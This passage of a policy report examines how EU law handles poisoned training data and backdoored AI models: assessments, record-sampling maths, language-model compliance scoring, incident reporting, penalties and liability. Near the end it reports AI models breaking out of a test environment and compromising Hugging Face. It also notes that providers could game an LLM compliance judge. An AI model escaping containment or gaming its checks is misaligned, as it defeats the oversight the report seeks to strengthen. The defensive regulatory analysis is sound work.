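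Self-assessment is quick, and the developer knows the model best. But a developer that did not suspect its labelling firm before the assessment will probably not suspect it during the assessment either. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Evidence on self-assessment will be hard to interpret, because a backdoor that a provider missed may never be found.

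### What the assessor sees

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a provider that assesses itself must check its quality management system against the Act, examine its technical documentation, and confirm that it developed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale.

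A notified body also starts with the documents, including the description of the training data and the provider's test reports. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data "where relevant", as far as its task requires. It can examine the model's parameters only after exhausting every other reasonable means and giving reasons for the request.

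Requiring assessors to try all other checks before examining a model's parameters makes it harder to search for backdoors. An assessor can compare the answers of two versions of a model without seeing the parameters, as Sun and colleagues did, but Khilar's method needs the parameters. A provider could delay a parameter search by insisting on this order. A standard could prevent this by requiring the provider to include a parameter search in its own test report, or by stating that tests of a model's answers are not enough to rule out a backdoor.

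Small firms may submit their documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has to design this form, and if the form doesn't require evidence about poisoning, an assessor will have to request it separately.

If the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the model before applying for another assessment. The notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, which should stop the provider from training the next version on the same false records. The rule also covers AI in medical devices, where assessors have had to examine the maker's quality management system and carry out periodic audits since the 2026 amendment. An audit on the maker's premises is a good opportunity to find out who can change the labels in the training data.

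Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, says in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members may need independent datasets for additional testing, as well as the manufacturer's own data. Independent data would help if an attacker had corrupted the manufacturer's test set to hide a drop in accuracy. It would not reveal a backdoor unless it happened to contain the trigger.

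### Presumption of conformity

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform, and the burden is on public authorities to show that it does not. This gives the provider a considerable advantage in cases of poisoning, because an authority may suspect a backdoor and still be unable to find it.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, adds that a document containing only recommendations cannot create a presumption. According to the brief, the cybersecurity standard is expected to define organisational measures as well as technical ones. The current draft only recommends organisational controls, so a provider could probably ignore them, including any advice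 on supervising employees, and keep the presumption.

Other evidence is weaker than a buyer might think. Under Article 42 of the Act, a system trained and tested on data from the setting where people will use it is presumed to meet the requirement to take account of that setting. A system trained and tested on data from the hospital that will use it can qualify even if a clerk falsified some of the diagnoses. Many companies may also show buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, but the Commission says that standard's goals do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

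Until the delayed harmonised standards arrive, providers have to justify their measures directly. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling on what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the Act. They expect the coming standards to describe procedures and leave most thresholds to providers. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and a threshold for resistance to poisoning would be at least as hard to agree on.

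In the meantime, a provider of credit-scoring software could list each way someone might corrupt its data or model, the measure it took in response, and the evidence that the measure works. For example, it might record that an employee could relabel repaid loans as defaults, that a second person must approve every change, and that reviewers caught 19 of 20 false changes in a trial. The provider should also explain why it left out any measure that the draft standard or the British code recommends. An assessor can check the list against both documents for obvious omissions.

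The missing standards affect providers unequally. A company selling face recognition has to hire an outside assessor because it has no standard to apply, while a company selling credit scores can assess its own compliance, even though nobody has defined the requirement it must meet.

### How many records an inspector must read

An assessor with access to the training data might want to read a random sample. Suppose a dataset has N records, of which K are poisoned, and a reviewer recognises a share r of the poisoned records that he or she sees. The chance P of recognising at least one in a sample of n records is approximately:

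P = 1 − (1 − rK/N)^n

To find the sample needed for a chosen P, the assessor can rearrange the formula:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − rK/N)

For a 95% chance, this is about 3N/(rK). The table assumes 250 poisoned records, which were enough in the 2025 pretraining experiments, and one minute to read each record.

| Records in the dataset | Poisoned records the reviewer recognises | Sample | Chance of finding at least one | Reading time |
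|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | All | 1,000 | 22% | 17 hours |
| 1 million | All | 12,000 | 95% | 200 hours |
| 1 million | Half | 24,000 | 95% | 400 hours |
| 100 million | All | 1.2 million | 95% | 20,000 hours |

Checking the last sample would take about 12 people a full year. By contrast, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate of up to two and a half days for a whole compliance assessment. If an assessor spent all 20 of those working hours reading records, the chance of finding a poisoned one among a million would be about 26%. China's minimum of 4,000 items has the same weakness, because it doesn't grow with the dataset.

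The formula also overstates how likely a review is to detect poisoning, because it treats each record as a separate chance to notice something. The records behind a backdoor often look alike, so a reviewer who misses one may miss them all. If nothing in a false diagnosis looks wrong, r is zero and reviewing more records will not help.

A reviewer who finds a false label still has to work out whether it is deliberate, and honest mistakes will probably far outnumber the three or so poisoned labels in a sample of 12,000.

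Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If 1% of the records entered the dataset without a signature or a log entry, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If all 300 have a proper history, an assessor can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records lack one. This is a useful check on whether the provider follows its own procedures, but it does not show that the dataset is free of poisoned records.

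An assessor who knows which supplier to suspect can read far fewer records. Suppose 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 of the million records, and all 250 false ones came from a single hospital. An assessor who didn't know which hospital to suspect would have to read about 240 records from each, or 12,000 in total, as before. If the assessor could identify the hospital from the access logs, reading 240 of its records would be enough.

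When a dataset is too large for people to read an adequate sample, software has to screen every record. Among the million X-rays, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate can find 225 of the 250 poisoned records by flagging about 10,000. A random sample of the same size would contain two or three. In a dataset of 100 million records, the same filter would flag about a million, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall to around 0.01% before people could check the flagged records.

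With automated screening, a notified body can certify only that a filter with known error rates has examined all the data and that someone has investigated what it flagged. The calculation also gives the body a good reason to ask for the entire dataset, because checking an extract of 1,000 records, even one the provider chose at random, would miss the attack 78% of the time.

### Using software to judge compliance documents

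Several research teams have tried to make assessments quicker and more consistent by turning the Act into checklists. Buscemi and colleagues sorted the Act's requirements into 11 groups and marked each check as either a control, such as an audit trail, or a test of how the system behaves. They also recorded whether each check concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

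Their technical robustness and safety group has seven checks, five of which are tests. The red-teaming check is meant to uncover vulnerabilities to attack, but they assigned it to processes and the finished product, not to the data or the model. An assessor who followed the list literally could attack the finished scan reader with images designed to fool it and never examine the labels it learned from. A checklist for poisoning should add separate tests of the data and the model.

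Punzi and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop questions that help a provider collect its evidence. They have not yet measured whether the questions lead to better assessments.

Marino and colleagues tested whether language models could judge compliance from a system's documentation. Little real documentation is public, so they had a language model write 120 extracts about invented high-risk systems for tasks such as credit scoring and emergency dispatch. They instructed it to make about two-thirds of the systems break the Act. Each extract dealt with one of five articles, including Article 10 on data and Article 15 on cybersecurity. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1, very unlikely to comply, to 5, very likely to comply. Ten language models then scored the same extracts.

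The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement with them was 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The weakest, o3 mini, scored 0.624 and was too lenient, giving a higher score than the experts on 54.2% of the extracts and a lower one on only 1.7%. When the researchers told another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its scores became less generous but agreed less with the experts' scores overall.

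The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a related scale, and they differed most on Articles 10 and 15, which matter most for poisoning. One extract about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the experts' middle score on these articles has therefore matched a score that is itself uncertain. Newer models may well do better than those tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, but they will face the same uncertainty until standards or courts settle what the Act requires.

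A more basic limit is that the models assessed only descriptions of systems, never a system or its data. A provider whose scan reader contains a backdoor may have excellent documents, particularly if it doesn't know about the backdoor. Marino and colleagues also warn that providers could learn to write documents that the model rates highly. A notified body could sensibly use a language model to find missing sections and contradictions, and spend the time it saves on testing. Some notified bodies already use AI, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, a report on a conference panel in November 2026.

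### Who pays the assessor, and whether there are enough of them

A provider that needs a notified body can choose which one to hire. Medical device makers also pay the body's fees, according to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*. A notified body known for long searches and frequent refusals may lose customers to a more lenient one.

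The Act limits this problem by requiring notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, and by requiring a provider to declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body. The declaration requirement stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer, but the provider can still choose a lenient body from the start.

The 2026 amendment has a better arrangement for a small group of systems. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body has less reason to please the provider. Legislators could extend this arrangement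 to all outside assessments. Regulators could also test assessors by submitting a deliberately backdoored model under a false company name and seeing which ones approve it.

There may not be enough qualified assessors for any of these arrangements to work well. Euronews (2025) quoted a warning in November that countries could not designate assessors until they had set up the national structures to do so.

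The 2026 amendment lets bodies already designated under several product laws apply through a single procedure. It also lets existing product assessors check AI for 18 months if they meet the Act's rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The duties for products begin on 2 August 2028, six months after the temporary power ends. A body whose application is still pending then might be unable to assess a scan reader whose maker needs a certificate.

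Designation as a notified body doesn't guarantee the right skills. A body with decades of experience of X-ray machines may employ nobody who can search a model for triggers. Countries could share a specialist laboratory so that each notified body would not have to hire its own team.

### When retraining requires a new assessment

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

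| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new records from the same hospitals, as planned | No |
| Adding records from a new source that the plan did not mention | Yes, if this affects compliance |
| Replacing the pre-trained model underneath, without having planned to | Very likely |
| Using a tool that ranks patients by urgency to decide who gets a loan | Yes |

A provider that assessed itself also decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body issued a certificate under Annex VII, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

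Full reassessment after every update would be impractical. For medical devices, the EU allows notified bodies up to 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, and up to 120 days to audit the quality management system. If both steps took that long, a company that retrained its software every quarter would have a new version ready before the assessor had finished with the last one.

A certificate can remain valid long after the supplier has replaced the version the assessor examined. The Act allows certificates to last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products. A face-recognition model retrained every quarter would go through 16 versions in four years, and an attacker could poison any of them after the assessment. The retraining would look like a planned change because neither the supplier nor the assessor would know that the new records were false.

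The notified body should approve the retraining procedure for several years but require new test results for every version. The retraining plan in the technical documentation could name the permitted data sources, limit how many records each source can add, and set the tests that each version must pass. The provider would sign each version and keep its test results for the notified body's next audit. If a version failed a test or used data from outside the permitted sources, the provider could not release it as a planned change. It would have to correct the version or ask the notified body whether the version needs a new assessment.

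## Inspections, incident reports and penalties once a system is in use

If the checks before sale all miss a backdoor, it may be discovered only when the system makes a strange mistake in use. The AI Act sets out what should happen then, from the provider's own monitoring to, if necessary, a withdrawal and a fine. An invented case illustrates these steps.

A company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency to ambulance services in several EU countries. This is a high-risk use under Annex III. The company retrains the software every quarter on records of the services' past calls, and someone has secretly added false ones. In March 2028 the software gives a low priority to a call about a woman with chest pains, and she dies before the ambulance arrives.

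### Noticing the fault

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems, to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

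Average figures probably won't reveal the attack. If the software ranks 100,000 calls a year and underrates 1% of them, it makes about 1,000 such mistakes. Chance alone could raise or lower that total by about 60, so twenty extra mistakes caused by a backdoor wouldn't stand out. The company would do better to run every serious mistake through the previous version as well, and to suspect the latest retraining if that version ranked the woman's call as urgent.

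The ambulance service may not connect the death with the software, because a supervisor could easily assume that the dispatcher misheard the caller. Once the service identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the service takes over the provider's reporting duties. This is useful when a foreign provider has gone out of business, although the service would have to investigate without the training data.

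### The report to the authority

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", affecting people in several countries | 2 days |
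| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause, and it can send an incomplete report first. It does not have to establish that anyone poisoned the data. The Commission's draft counts misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as incidents or malfunctions, whatever the cause. This prevents a company from delaying its report while it looks for a culprit, but an authority may assume that the report describes an ordinary software error. The reporting form should therefore include a question about whether and how the provider has checked for tampering.

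The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. The ambulance software's next quarterly retraining could do both. The company should copy the model, its data and its logs, inform the authority, and then switch to an earlier version. It doesn't need to wait for permission, so this could take hours rather than days.

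Some incidents are not reported to the authority under this article. Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, while device law covers deaths and injuries. The same limit applies to banks that already report technology incidents under DORA. An incident involving a poisoned scan reader would therefore be reported separately from one involving poisoned ambulance software, and someone would have to compare the two reports to notice a common supplier.

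The draft also interprets the duty on fundamental rights as covering only significant interference "on a large scale", but an attacker can aim a backdoor at one person. If a poisoned face-recognition system led the police to arrest the wrong man, and he suffered no serious harm to his health, the provider could argue that it had nothing to report. That is a poor result for a security rule, because an attack on one person may be a trial run for a larger attack.

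The starting date of the duty to report serious incidents is not entirely clear. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but the main duties for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. A cautious provider would report such incidents before then.

### Reporting before anyone is harmed

If the company had found the false records in January, two months before the woman's death, Article 73 would not have required a report, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms. But several other duties apply before any harm occurs.

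| Rule | What triggers it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or rights | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer has reason to think so | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a digital product | First warning within 24 hours |
| GDPR | Someone unlawfully alters personal data, and this is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours |

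The reporting duties on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page have applied since 11 September 2026. An incident can be severe under the Act if it is merely capable of damaging a product's ability to protect important data or functions, so a planted backdoor could qualify. The Act does not cover medical devices.

These duties allow the company not to report in some cases. If it found 250 false records but could not make the software misbehave, it might conclude that the system presented no real risk. That conclusion would be unsafe because tests easily miss backdoors. The reports also go to different authorities, and a data protection officer who reads about altered call records may not realise that a model has learned from them. Lawmakers could require a single report whenever a provider confirms that someone has tampered with the data or model behind a high-risk system in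 use.

### What the authority can examine

The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which could include telling ambulance services to stop using the software. It then has to find out what went wrong. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task, including remote access where appropriate. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

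Article 74 does not mention a model's parameters, which is where a backdoor is. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance partly fills this gap by letting authorities carry out unannounced inspections, obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector posing as a buyer for an ambulance service could get the version that customers receive and compare its hash with that of the version the company submitted.

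The investigation may stall if the company built its software on another developer's general-purpose model. The authority can then ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, for information. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. A provider outside the EU has to appoint a representative inside it, whom the authority can question. But if a labelling firm on another continent falsified the records, European inspectors have no automatic right to enter its office. The provider remains responsible, and should have secured a right of inspection in its contract with the firm.

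The main difficulty is that providers may delete the evidence before anyone discovers an attack. They must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but they may delete logs after six months, and the Act sets no period for keeping the training data itself. An authority that learns of an attack years later could find that the dataset described in the documentation no longer exists. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data, but only after it has started looking into them. A rule against poisoning should require providers to keep the training data, or at least a signed list of its hashes, for as long as they keep the documentation.

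### Orders and withdrawal

If the authority finds that the software breaks the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can allow at most 15 working days to do so. That is too little time to investigate a large dataset, retrain a model and test it properly, so returning to a clean earlier version may be the only way to keep the software in use. The evaluation before the order has no such limit and is likely to take much longer.

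If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the software from its national market or have it withdrawn or recalled. The authority must notify the other EU countries and the Commission, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. If someone does, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. During a dispute, software banned in one country could still be used on patients in another.

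For products such as medical devices, authorities follow the product law's own procedure if it gives equivalent protection.

### Fines

The Act punishes a company for failing to take appropriate measures, not for being attacked. Under Article 99(4), a provider that breaches its main duties, including protection against poisoning, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 99(5), a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

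Fines are capped at the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for smaller ones. The lower cap now also applies to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million on the balance sheet.

| Provider's annual turnover | Maximum for poor protection | Maximum for misleading answers |
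|---|---|---|
| €10 million, small firm | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| €120 million, small mid-cap | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| €400 million, large firm | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| €2 billion, large firm | €60 million | €20 million |

When deciding the size of a penalty, the authority considers the harm, whether the company was negligent, what protection it had in place, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the problem itself. A company that hid the false records would face a much larger penalty than one that reported them in January.

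Article 99(4) lists the offences subject to the €15 million limit but oddly omits Article 73, so the limit does not expressly apply to a provider that fails to notify the authority. The list does include the deployer's duties under Article 26, so an ambulance service that failed to notify the provider could face a fine up to that limit. Each country must still set a penalty in its own law for breaches of Article 73, and a provider with no reporting procedure at all would also breach the quality management rules, which are covered. The AI Office can fine the companies under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision, and can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply.

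Each country decides how far it will fine public bodies, so a public hospital or police force may face nothing worse than an order.

Authorities cannot yet fine anyone under the Act for failing to protect a high-risk system from poisoning, because that duty has not begun to apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to the same €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. Any fine under the Act for poor protection against poisoning before late 2027 will probably go to the developer of one of the largest of these models.

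### When the provider followed the standard

A company that follows a harmonised standard can still be ordered to remove a risk. Article 82 requires the authority to issue such an order when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A fine for poor security would be hard to justify, though, if the company had fully met the standard and no known test could have detected the backdoor.

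The presumption of conformity does not excuse a company that ignored its own monitoring results, misled an inspector or failed to do what the standard required. The only harmonised standard for the Act that had appeared by October 2026 deals with quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service. A provider that follows it may be able to show that it has good incident-reporting procedures, but not that it protects its training data well enough.

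If the standard itself is at fault, the authority must say so when it notifies the other countries. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. Otherwise, other providers could legally keep using the same inadequate defence.

### Purchasing, certificates and insurance

Losing public customers could hurt the ambulance software company more than a fine of €300,000. EU procurement law lets public buyers exclude a supplier for grave professional misconduct, or for serious failures in an earlier contract that led to early termination, damages or a similar sanction. The exclusion can last up to three years from the event. A supplier can end it sooner by paying compensation, helping investigators and fixing the cause, which gives the company a reason to cooperate. But each buyer decides separately, and a hospital in another country may never hear of the problem.

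A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. However, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, so there is often no certificate to withdraw. Financial supervisors can revoke a bank's licence, but if a single credit model were poisoned, they would more likely order the bank to stop using it.

An insurer can make security controls a condition of cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a company that had falsely promised to sign its models and restrict access to its training data. Such conditions work best for controls that are easy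 to verify after a loss. Insurers have few past cases from which to price the risk of poisoning, so they may prefer to exclude it, which would leave victims less likely to be compensated.

### American enforcement

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15, so regulators have to use more general laws. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable safeguards. The alleged failings included using poor-quality images and not properly testing the system's accuracy. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The case did not involve poisoning, but ordering a company to delete a model would also be a suitable remedy when the model has been poisoned.

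The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. It also has no authority over such practices by banks, police forces or most non-profit hospitals, but it could still act against the companies that sell them AI.

State attorneys general, who enforce state consumer laws, can also act. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patient records for hospitals, over allegedly misleading claims about the software's accuracy. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy and the product's risks. A supplier that advertised its model as "free of backdoors" could face a similar case. Because a supplier that made no promises would be harder to pursue, such cases may encourage suppliers to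 say less.

### Claims for damages

The dead woman's family may want compensation, which a fine does not provide. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for death, injury and some property damage caused by a defect, even if they were not negligent.

A court must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether the ambulance software was defective. The company cannot reduce its liability because an attacker contributed to the harm. It also remains responsible for defects caused by software updates within its control, or by the lack of updates needed to keep the software safe. If the company is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer or the company's representative instead.

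The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It will presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. An authority's finding that the company had breached the AI Act could therefore help the family considerably. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely.

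The company's best defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence fits a well-hidden backdoor, although a country can choose not to allow it. The family could reply that access logs or a second check of the labels would have exposed the false records, even if testing the model would not have. Following a voluntary standard is not in itself a defence.

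Late discovery of poisoning hinders a lawsuit less than it hinders an inspection. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product going on sale, or within 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten- or 25-year period.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Someone refused a loan because of a poisoned credit model, or wrongly arrested but not injured, would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some of those claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

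### How ready the authorities are

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marked three of those eight as awaiting a final decision. One of the three was Spain, whose agency AESIA had already written detailed guidance on poisoning.

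Each country needs one authority to supervise systems in use and one to oversee notified bodies. By 17 June, nine countries had named both, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) found that several countries still had no authority on the Commission's list of 7 September.

An authority's name is also a poor guide to whether it can find a backdoor. Italy's contact point is its national cybersecurity agency, while Latvia's is a consumer rights centre. The Act requires countries to provide enough staff with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity, and the Commission must designate testing centres to advise them. Those centres could greatly help small countries, which may see a suspected poisoning only once in several years.

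The AI Office is further along, but small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Whistleblowers could be especially valuable in poisoning cases, because a colleague of the person who altered the records may be the only witness.

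The first major test of incident reporting under the EU AI Act concerned an AI system that escaped control, not data poisoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a site from which many developers download models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, notes that OpenAI also informed the AI Office, and warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

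*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents. Campaigners and researchers were urging it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their models. National authorities will need the same capacity by December 2027, when they start to receive incident reports about AI systems used for credit scoring, face matching and emergency calls.
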